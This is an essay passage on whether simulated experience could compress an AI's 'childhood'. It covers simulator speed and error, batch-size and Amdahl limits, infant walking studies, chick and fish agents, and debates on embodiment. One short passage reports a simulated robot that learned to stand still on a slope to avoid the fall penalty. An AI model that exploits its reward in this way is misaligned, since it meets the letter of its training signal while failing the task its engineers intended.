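*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven GPU simulators with a real experiment in which a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes. The team recorded where the cubes were after five seconds in 16 real runs and 16 copies of each simulation, then paired simulated cubes with real ones to minimise the average distance between pairs. ManiSkill came closest, with an average distance of 2.5 centimetres, followed by MJX at 4.0. The team measured friction and bounciness only approximately, so some of the distance may come from the measurements instead of the simulators.

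Zhang and colleagues also found that when many copies ran at once, copies that started from identical conditions could end differently, and so could repeated runs of the same program. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a collision can magnify a tiny difference into a large one. A reset therefore restores the starting state but doesn't guarantee the same outcome. This may do little harm in training, where engineers add noise on purpose, but it makes a rare failure hard to reproduce and investigate.

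Camera images slow the loop much more. Many walking policies need only a few dozen numbers at each step, such as joint angles and body tilt, but a robot looking for a cup needs images, which the simulator has to draw. In *GS-Playground*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that draws realistic scenes from huge numbers of small coloured blobs, a method called Gaussian splatting. On one RTX 4090, it produces about 10,000 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels, shared among 2,048 robots. They present this as a breakthrough, and for realistic images it probably is one, but each robot gets only about five images a second. If a real camera takes thirty, each simulated robot runs at a sixth of real speed, and 15 minutes of computing produces about 83 hours of video, compared with the 10,240 hours in the first example.

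One solution is to use lower-resolution images. Almuzairee and Christensen shrank each image to 16 by 16 pixels, 1/1,200 as many as in a 640 by 480 image. Larger images took longer to process and didn't reduce the number of attempts the arm needed. Such small images are fine for finding a can at close range but would hardly be enough for reading a label or a face.

Soft objects are slow to simulate because they can move in so many ways. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box. A tea towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and each point pulls on its neighbours. UniLab and GS-Playground handle only rigid bodies, and ByteDance left the softness of real fingertips out of its simulated hand to save time.

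Simulated people are slow for another reason. The physics program moves 4,096 robots by repeating a calculation that takes little compute, but 4,096 conversations require a large language model to write 4,096 separate replies. Each conversation can still run at ten times real time if the model takes two seconds to write what a person would take twenty seconds to say. If an engineer brings in real people because the simulated ones are too polite, k is one for that part of the training, and N is the number of people willing to take part.

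The fastest simulation speeds are for a robot with rigid limbs and no camera, alone in its environment. A simulated childhood would run more slowly because it would need nearly everything that slows a simulator down, including soft bodies, vision and other agents.

### Many short lives or one long one

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* in which a year passes for the two people inside while one day passes outside. People who talk about a childhood in hours seem to imagine something similar. A GPU simulator instead runs thousands of copies of an agent at once, each for ten minutes at roughly normal speed. At the speed of Naik and colleagues' copies, one copy would need nearly eight years to live through a ten-year childhood. Engineers could run fewer copies and make each one faster, but only up to the limit set by how quickly a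 processor can do one step after another.

Whether this matters depends on how well many short lives can replace a long one. For a single skill, they can do so up to a point. Averaging over more attempts gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the policy, but once the estimate is good enough, further attempts add little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a rough rule for this in 2018:

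$$S(B)=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B^{*}}{B}\right)$$

B is the *batch size*, the amount of experience that goes into each update, and S is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of skill. S_min is the number needed with unlimited experience per update, and B* is the batch size at which returns start to diminish noticeably. Suppose S_min is 1,000 and B* is 10,000. A batch of 10,000 then requires 2,000 updates, and a batch of a million requires 1,010. The larger batch nearly halves the number of updates, which have to happen one after another, but uses about fifty times as much experience in total.

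The useful batch size varies with the task. Seo and colleagues found that humanoids learned better as the batch size increased, up to about 8,000, and that extra copies helped most when the robot had to imitate a difficult movement such as a dance. Almuzairee and Christensen found that training their robot arm with a batch of 512 was just as stable and made each update quicker.

Some learning also has to happen in order. A robot that can't yet stand gets no useful practice at carrying soup, however many copies of it are trying. If ten skills each build on the last and each takes an hour of training, the sequence takes ten hours. More copies may shorten each hour, but they can't learn the tenth skill first. More copies also don't help when consequences are slow to appear. If an agent needs a year with somebody to find out whether it has treated her well, each of a thousand copies still needs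 a simulated year, and only a faster simulation shortens the wait.

### Thirty years in 140 days

In *Brain Inspired AGI and the Lifetime Anchor*, Steven Byrnes (2021) considers how quickly a machine could go through a human upbringing. He assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually work it out. He uses an estimate from Cotra's report that simulating the first 30 years of a brain's life would take about 10²⁴ operations. He thinks an efficient program might need fewer, while Cotra allowed for far more. AlphaStar used about 10²³ operations in 14 days. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, so the simulation would run at about 80 times real speed.

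Byrnes says that this works only if the new algorithm can spread over many processors as well as AlphaStar's did. AlphaStar did this partly by playing many separate games at once, which weakens the comparison. To give one machine 30 continuous years of experience in 140 days, engineers would have to divide a single simulated brain among many chips. By one measure of how fast computers pass messages, the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain in real time. If so, an upbringing might take decades. Byrnes thinks this is too pessimistic. The measure assumes that nearly every signal travels from one chip to another, but most connections in a brain are short and would stay within a chip.

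The alternative is to merge what separate copies learn. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a machine with a mind like an eight-year-old's, each spending an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Ordinary neural networks routinely combine this kind of separate experience, since every update to a walking policy merges what thousands of copies have done. Nobody knows whether a more brainlike algorithm would allow it, and Byrnes's post assumes the worst case, that it wouldn't. He guesses that frequent merging could fit 30 years of experience into a shorter life, but some things have to be learned before others, as multiplication does before exponentiation, so he doesn't know whether that means 15 years or two.

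One commenter is more optimistic, arguing that harder and more varied tasks allow larger batches before the extra experience goes to waste, so a machine learning about everything could use almost any amount of hardware. The commenter cites an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 updates with small batches but only 3,000 when each update used all the data. This is a good answer to the worry about diminishing returns but a weaker one to the worry about order, because a collection of photographs is complete before training starts, whereas what a child experiences at six depends on what she learned to do at five.

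### The part that stays in real time

Suppose that most of a machine's education can run in simulation but some of it can't. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, when he was thinking about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a fraction f of a process has to run at its original speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

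$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{f+\dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

If 5% of a process has to happen in real time, speeding up the rest makes the whole process about 20 times faster, whether the speed-up is 1,000-fold or a million-fold. Twenty years of education would still take a year. With a 1,000-fold speed-up, cutting the real-time part from 5% to 1% makes the whole process about 91 times faster, so an engineer who already has that speed-up gains far more from avoiding real-world work than from a faster simulator.

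The law applies to ordinary robotics too. If each round of a project takes 11 hours of training and 24 hours of tests on the real robot, cutting the training to 15 minutes makes the round only about 1.4 times faster.

Byrnes considers the possibility that a machine could reach human-level ability only by controlling a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. Twenty thousand hours would take more than two years even if the robot never stopped. He thinks this is very unlikely to be necessary. He expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end, and points out that people who grew up in the real world learn to get around in virtual reality very quickly. This is some evidence that skills transfer between the two, but the robot's skills would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from virtual worlds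 to the real one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader argument about real-time limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines very large numbers of AI systems that work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but he expects them to speed up progress in biology only about tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of it into 5 to 10. One of his reasons is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, which limits how fast experiments on them can run. In Amdahl's terms, a tenfold limit means that about a tenth of the work can't go any faster.

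Amodei also expects clever systems to find ways around such limits over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require a live animal. In robotics, f can shrink in the same way. Once somebody has measured how a motor responds, many later projects can simulate it. With enough robots, real-world practice can also run in parallel, so only the steps that must happen in sequence limit the speed. But running a simulator doesn't reveal what its makers left out, and checking for that takes time in the real world.

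### The best case for speed

Speed can help engineers remove a simulator's errors, although it has no direct effect on them. Seo and colleagues point out that engineers have to retrain the policy after every correction. If training takes 11 hours, they can make about one correction a day, but if it takes 15 minutes, they can make as many as their tests on the real robot allow. These corrections reduce E_sim in the formula for real-world error, whereas more attempts in an unchanged simulator would not.

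Speed also makes wider randomization more practical. OpenAI's robot hand needed about thirty times as much practice when everything was randomized, which is much easier to accept if the original training takes only minutes. In tests by Naik and colleagues, a robot on a wet vinyl sheet fell in three of ten trials after training with fixed friction and in none after training with varied friction. Chance could explain that difference, but not the result on a slope in a hall built to resemble the Moon's surface. There, a policy trained without any randomization fell in nine of ten attempts to walk across the slope, while one that had practised on simulated slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed or stopped partway. Practising on those slopes adds only a few minutes to the training.

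Fast training also lets engineers try more designs. At 15 minutes a run, one graphics card can test 96 reward formulas a day, compared with two at eleven hours a run. Reward formulas for humanoids often have more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, which makes it quicker to find out which terms matter. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* says the company's simulator has made evaluating policies about a hundred times faster, though the company is describing its own product. Turing also hoped to speed up the search for a good design, not the education itself.

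The benefit of fast training still depends on somebody noticing what to change. Naik and colleagues suspect that their robot stopped on a slope because it had learned in simulation that standing still avoids the penalty for falling. They could change the reward and train a new policy in about 15 minutes, but they found the problem by testing the robot on the slope.

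## Simulated experience compared with animal and child development

Psychologists have measured some of what infants do all day, so researchers can check what a childhood's worth of experience contains. A few laboratories have also trained artificial agents in virtual copies of the chambers and tanks where real animals were raised.

### How much infants practise

Researchers studying how babies learn to walk used to have them walk in a straight line. Babies tend to wander off the line or stop to pick lint off the carpet, one researcher recalls in Popular Science. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues instead filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mini marathons* gives a daily total of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which is equivalent to six hours at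 that rate.

Beginning walkers fall more than the average suggests. In *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, Marencakova, Price and colleagues (2019) analysed twenty home videos, each under a minute long. Five of the ten beginners fell at least once, while none of the ten better walkers did.

Infants start practising with their legs long before they walk. Smith, Trujillo-Priego and colleagues (2015), in *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*, put sensors on the ankles of twelve babies aged 1 to 12 months and counted about 15,000 movements a day in each leg. The babies who moved more walked later, by about 41 days for every extra thousand movements an hour. Smith and colleagues can't fully explain this, and a correlation among twelve babies may mean very little, but it doesn't support the idea that more activity means faster learning.

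Infants in middle-class families also hear 2,150 words an hour, or more than 30 million by the age of three, according to an estimate from Adolph quoted by the parenting website Growing Your Baby. That implies about 14,000 hours of listening. Meta trained its language model Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much language.

Recordings of what infants see are much scarcer. In the SAYCam project, three babies wore head cameras for about two hours a week until they were roughly two and a half. Together they recorded less than 500 hours of video.

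### Comparing a toddler with a walking robot

A toddler who plays for six hours a day will play for about 1,260 hours, or 52 full days, between the ages of 12 and 19 months. At average rates, she will take three million steps and fall 21,000 times. The four-legged robot that Naik and colleagues trained got 58 days of simulated experience in eleven minutes. The two totals are similar, but that alone doesn't show that the robot had the equivalent of a toddler's practice.

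But the toddler lived her 52 days in one body and in order, so what she learned one week affected what she tried the next. Each copy of the robot had only about ten minutes of experience. The robot only practised walking, while in the same hours the toddler also carried toys, watched other people and heard about 2.7 million words.

The child had also spent a year kicking, sitting and crawling before the count began. A "step" in robot training is a round of motor commands, not a footstep.

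Larger totals are no easier to interpret. Skild's policy trained for 1,000 simulated years but learned only how to move. Simulated years are a reasonable measure of how much practice engineers gave a learner, but a poor measure of how far it has developed.

### Bodies that change

An infant's body grows as it learns, while a robot's normally stays the same throughout training unless engineers vary it. Growth can make a skill seem to disappear. A newborn held upright will often move its legs as if stepping, but it stops at about two months and usually doesn't start again until near the end of the first year.

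Baggs, Raja and Anderson (2020), in *Extended Skill Learning*, describe how the psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues explained why infants stop making the stepping movements they made as newborns. Their legs put on fat faster than muscle and become too heavy to lift. The infants can still produce the movement when their legs get some help. A three-month-old might step again when held in water, and a seven-month-old when held over a moving treadmill.

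Infants also learn with help from their surroundings. They pull themselves up on furniture, then shuffle along it, or walk while holding a parent's fingers. Baggs and colleagues regard the furniture as part of the skill at that stage, because it holds the body steady while the child learns what standing feels like. Later, the child steadies herself partly by sight. A toddler can easily fall over if experimenters move the walls of a room towards her, even though the floor hasn't moved.

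A simulator could reproduce all of this. Engineers can make a simulated body heavier as training goes on, or give it something to hold. They have had little reason to, because a company that wants a robot to walk will build it with adult proportions and strong motors from the start.

### Walking off the edge

Infants who have just learned to walk will sometimes walk off a high drop-off. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, tested this on a platform with a drop adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, which is more than the infants' height. Mothers stood on the far side and either called their infants over or told them to stop. An experimenter caught any infant who fell.

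At the highest drop, new walkers stepped off in 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and in 30% even when their mothers told them not to. Going over the edge was rare among infants of the same age who could only crawl, and among 18-month-olds who had been walking for about five months. The study included only ten new walkers, but an earlier study with the same kind of platform found a similar rate of 50%.

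The new walkers had about three and a half months of crawling experience, not reliably less than the crawlers had. Whatever they had learned about edges while crawling apparently didn't carry over to walking. Since children also have to relearn some things, a robot policy's failure in a new body doesn't prove that machines learn only superficially.

The experimenter also caught infants who fell, so a fall was about as harmless as a simulator's reset. Each infant had already made about 44 attempts at various drops earlier in the session, yet many of the new walkers still stepped off. In everyday life, they learn over weeks and months. *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, a review, similarly concludes that wariness of heights depends heavily on experience moving around. Mothers notice that for a period after starting to crawl, a baby would go over the edge of a bed if nobody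 stopped it. These findings are good evidence for the first step in the argument for a simulated childhood, at least for moving about safely.

### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

Comparing hours of experience can't show whether a machine would learn what an animal learns, because their experiences differ. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his colleagues proposed a stricter standard, the *embodied Turing test*. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a virtual animal passes if its behaviour in a virtual environment is indistinguishable from the living animal's.

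Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, ran a version that starts at birth. They used data from chicks, which can walk on their first day. The chicks hatched in the dark, and each then lived alone in a white chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks *imprint* on an object they see early in life, which means they stay close to it as they would to their mother.

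In the second week, one screen showed this object from one of twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was a closer pixel-by-pixel match to the original picture. A chick could therefore choose correctly only if it had learned something about the object's shape beyond the views it had seen.

The team then built the same chamber in a video game engine and raised 312 agents in it. Each had a camera, a small vision network and a policy trained with PPO. Nobody rewarded the agents for approaching the object. Their only reward was *curiosity*, a bonus for seeing something new or hard to predict. One of the three versions calculated it like this:

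$$r_t=\left\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

Here z is a compressed version of what the agent sees next, and ẑ is the agent's prediction of z from what it sees now and the action it takes. The reward increases as the prediction gets worse. Each agent trained for a million steps and was reset to a random position every thousand steps.

| Result | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the imprinted object, with the other screen blank | 88% | 59% |
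| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognized the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The agents also differed greatly from one another, although they had the same design and were trained in the same white room. Pak and colleagues speculate that animals have developmental programs that bring nearly every individual to the same useful result. A chick that fails to recognize its mother will probably die, whereas engineers rarely require such consistency because they can train a hundred agents and keep the best one.

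The agents' reward may explain part of the gap. Imprinting attracts chicks to familiar things, whereas the agents were rewarded for seeking new ones. In the test, 21% of the agents favoured the unfamiliar object. Pak and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents recognized objects by superficial appearance, but agents seeking novelty might have made the same choice. The experiment shows that these curiosity rewards don't produce chick-like behaviour in a chick's surroundings, though another reward might.

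### Why a second study of the chicks reached the opposite result

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used the same chick data and found that vision transformers did as well as the chicks. These networks divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They usually learn from millions of photographs, but Pandey and colleagues trained theirs on 80,000 images from a camera moving around the virtual chamber, or a little over two hours of video.

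The network learned without labels, by treating images that follow one another closely as views of the same thing. For the image at moment t, it minimized:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_k)/\tau}}$$

The function sim measures how similar the network's descriptions z of two images are, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the description of an image is similar to those of the next two images, which follow within about 0.3 seconds, and different from those of other images. Training therefore makes the descriptions of successive views of a turning object more similar.

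After this training, the networks recognized the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Performance improved steadily with the number of images. An older type of network with more built-in assumptions about images scored about seven percentage points higher.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the studies tested different abilities. Pandey and colleagues froze the trained network, then used labelled examples to teach a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects based on the network's descriptions of them. This showed that the descriptions contained enough information to tell the objects apart. The chicks had no labels, and they also had to want to find their object and walk over to it. A version without labels at any stage still beat chance, but the main comparison used the classifier trained on labels.

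The networks also learned passively, from images in a fixed order. Nobody knows how many "images" a chick sees, but Pandey and colleagues estimate 430,000 on the first day, assuming ten a second and twelve hours awake. On that estimate, the networks trained on fewer images than a chick sees in a day, though they went through them a hundred times.

So a bare room with one object contains enough information to learn to recognize that object. Pak and colleagues had reached the same view from earlier work on vision networks, and they suspect their own agents fell short in memory, decision-making and action.

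### Fish that learn to keep together

Artificial fish have come closer to matching real ones. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate virtual tanks and trained them with PPO and curiosity. Real zebrafish that grow up with companions of one colouring later prefer that colouring, whatever their own. The artificial fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near fish of the colour they had grown up with. Five of the eight spent more than 90% of their time there, but the other three spent only 55% to 63%.

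A larger study followed the behaviour as it developed. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, compared artificial fish with zebrafish measured over their first weeks. Real fish gradually begin to turn towards one another. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, this rule roughly predicts how likely it is to turn to the first side:

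$$P=p_s\,\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2}+(1-p_s)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

The number p_s is the share of time the fish attends to the others. In those moments it heads for one of them at random, and otherwise it is equally likely to turn either way. In real fish, p_s rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days. With three fish on one side and none on the other, the chance of turning towards them therefore rises from about 50% to about 74%.

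The artificial fish followed the same rule, and their p_s also rose during the early and middle stages of training. They received no reward for staying together. McGraw and colleagues had predicted this, because other fish are usually the least predictable things in a tank and a curious fish should learn to keep them in view. Real fish also swim side by side, but the artificial fish swam mostly in front of or behind one another, probably because they had a single forward-facing eye.

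The artificial fish matched real fish in their course of development, but the experiment can't show that they learned as fast, because McGraw and colleagues saved the networks at twenty evenly spaced points in training and treated each point as one day of a fish's life. All four kinds of curiosity they tried produced the pattern, so the experiment shows that a simple motive is enough for shoaling but not which motive real fish have.

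Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to fish that sense and communicate with electricity. In *Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish*, they trained simulated fish to forage together. Some learned to signal less while benefiting from the signals of others, as real fish do. This was not a matched rearing experiment, so it provides less evidence about development.

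Shoaling also suits simulation unusually well. A young fish grows up among other young fish that know as little as it does, so copies of the learner make suitable companions. Copies would be less suitable for simulating the development of a human infant, who grows up with adults.

### What a newborn starts with

Even an exact copy of an animal's surroundings leaves out what the animal is born with. One example is *object permanence*, the expectation that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised from birth in virtual worlds where no object ever passed behind another. When an object later disappeared behind one of two screens, they went to the correct screen. In a second experiment, chicks grew up watching objects vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another, as if by teleportation.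 After thousands of these events, they still searched as if objects stayed where they had disappeared.

A world model trained on the same scenes would have learned that objects teleport, which would be correct in the chamber but useless on a farm. The chicks' behaviour suggests that object permanence forms before hatching, so even a complete record of a chick's experience would not explain where object permanence came from.

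Comparisons of learning speed between children and machines are hard to interpret. If a child needs 1,000 hours to learn something and a machine needs a million, the machine may have a worse learning method, or it may be learning things the child was born with. Limiting the machine to 1,000 hours would then make it much less capable.

Evolution can't have supplied everything, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the strength of every connection in a brain. But the genome can specify a body, a learning rule and a few strong preferences. A preference for faces, for example, would take little information to encode and would change what an infant spends the next year looking at.

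Evolution can make learning faster through the body alone. Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese, Surya Ganguli and Fei-Fei Li demonstrated this in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), which describes simulated creatures that both evolve and learn:

1. The program creates a few hundred random bodies, each a head with jointed limbs.
2. Each creature learns by trial and error to move across some terrain, starting with no skill at all.
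3. Creatures compete in small groups, and the winner has a child with a slightly altered body.
4. The child inherits the body but none of what its parent learned, so it has to start learning from the beginning.

Each run tried about 4,000 bodies and gave each one five million steps of practice. Within ten generations, the creatures learned in about half the time their ancestors had needed. This is a *Baldwin effect*, in which evolution favours individuals that learn something useful sooner. The better bodies were more stable and used less energy. Bodies that evolved on hilly ground, or had to push a box across it, learned new tasks better than those that evolved on a flat floor.

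The last generation of creatures learned quickly, but this depended on the billions of steps its ancestors had taken. Counting only its own five million steps would make the task seem much easier than it was. Similarly, counting only a child's 14,000 waking hours leaves out hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The experiment doesn't show how a brain might evolve, since every creature's network started from random settings, and the tasks mostly involved movement.

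### Whether a mind needs a body

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the classic experiment in favour of embodiment. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a small carousel, where one kitten walked in a circle, pulling the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to stretch out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop under glass.

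This is strong evidence that sight alone didn't teach the kittens to guide their movements, but it's much weaker evidence about intelligence in general. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passengers passed the same tests. They had apparently lacked a connection between what they saw and what their legs did, and it formed quickly. Dreamer 4's world model similarly learned mostly from *Minecraft* video without recorded actions, and needed only a small amount of video with them.

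Linda Smith and Michael Gasser made a broader case in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), which draws six lessons from babies. They advise anyone building an intelligent machine to give it several senses, let it develop gradually, put it in a physical world, let it explore, raise it among people and teach it a language. A child who shakes a rattle sees, hears and feels the same event at once, so what she learns through one sense can improve the others. Exploring lets her discover problems nobody set for her.

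"The Development of Embodied Cognition: Six Lessons from Babies" explains well how babies learn so much, but it can't show that other ways of learning would fail, because every baby has all six of the advantages it describes. Language models have since learned mathematics and programming to a high level with only one of the six, language, or two if conversation counts as social contact. Even if they rely on the embodied experience of the people who wrote their training texts, they gained its benefits without having bodies.

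A network can also learn more directly from someone else's physical experience. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of SAYCam video from a single child, about 1% of his waking life, together with the words people said around him. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the right picture from four options 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Although the network never moved, what it saw in the video depended on where the child had chosen to look.

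Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk. When Axel von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease in 2002, their average intelligence was about the same as that of their siblings and other healthy children, so taking thousands of steps a day can't be essential for normal intelligence. But these children could see, hear and feel, most could talk, and other people brought objects and experiences to them. They also had human brains. Their results therefore aren't evidence that a machine can do without a body.

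The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues forcefully against embodiment in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), while asking why people need so much less data than neural networks. One popular answer is that children receive a huge amount of information through their senses. Gwern replies that most of it is repetitive and predictable, and that deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability. Another answer is that children choose what to learn. Gwern doubts that they choose well, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

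Gwern says that training on robot data has so far not improved performance on other tasks, while robots have benefited greatly from models trained on text and pictures. FetchMan fits the second claim, since it depended heavily on a network trained on photographs. The first claim is weaker evidence against the importance of embodiment than it sounds, because robot recordings are scarce and mostly show a few simple tasks. Their failure to help doesn't show what a rich embodied life would contribute. Deaf and blind people also have bodies, so their example is evidence against the importance of any one sense more than against the importance of embodiment.

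Gwern's speculative explanation is that brains are enormous networks that learn in an unusual way from small amounts of varied data. If this is right, a better training method would help machines more than a simulated childhood would.

### Chiang's objection

Ted Chiang's objection concerns time as well as bodies. In a talk for a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, he claimed that life experience can't be compressed or bypassed with shortcuts, and that dealing with unintelligent beings can't replace what one learns from intelligent ones. In his 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, owners raise digital creatures over many years, and one character concludes that it takes twenty years to produce the common sense people get from twenty years in the world.

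Taken literally, the first claim is false. Data is incompressible if no program shorter than the data can reproduce it, but ordinary experience is full of repetition. An overnight video of a child's bedroom, for example, compresses to a tiny fraction of its original size.

Chiang more plausibly means that no short list of rules could replace what a person learns by living. Early attempts to write down common sense by hand failed, which supports him. Schools and books are a partial counterexample. A teenager can learn in a year some mathematics that took centuries to discover, but she needs a lot of experience before the lessons make sense.

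Even if experience can't be compressed, it may be possible to run it faster. An agent in an accelerated simulator would have all the same experiences in less real time. The novella itself points out that once a creature has grown up, anyone can copy it, so only the first one has to take twenty years.

The claim about intelligent company is harder to answer. A simulator can run a physical environment faster than real time, but real people can't interact any faster, and the simulated people now available are unreliable substitutes. How much this matters depends on how much of what children learn requires real people. A toddler could probably learn to cope with stairs without them, but could hardly learn what her brother finds funny.

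### Simulated infants

Researchers can now test such questions with a simulated baby. MIMo, which Dominik Mattern, Jochen Triesch and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the body of an 18-month-old, with two eyes, touch sensors all over its skin, and a sense of balance and of its own posture. In early experiments, it learned to reach for objects, stand up, and touch parts of its own body. A 2025 version grows from the size of a newborn to that of a two-year-old, and its muscles strengthen and its eyesight sharpens as it grows. Its nerve signals also take time to arrive.

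MIMo supplies several things that ordinary robot training leaves out, including the changing body that Thelen found important. Its developers built it mainly to study how infants develop. Researchers could use it to test Thelen's explanation by making its legs gain fat faster than muscle, or to find out whether a curious agent that has just learned to walk will step off a 90-centimetre drop.

The agent still learns its skills in separate experiments, in a world made mostly of rigid objects and without a caregiver. To give it something closer to an infancy, its developers would have to add someone who holds its hands while it learns to walk, catches it at the edge of the bed and talks to it for most of the day, though a language model could supply the speech.
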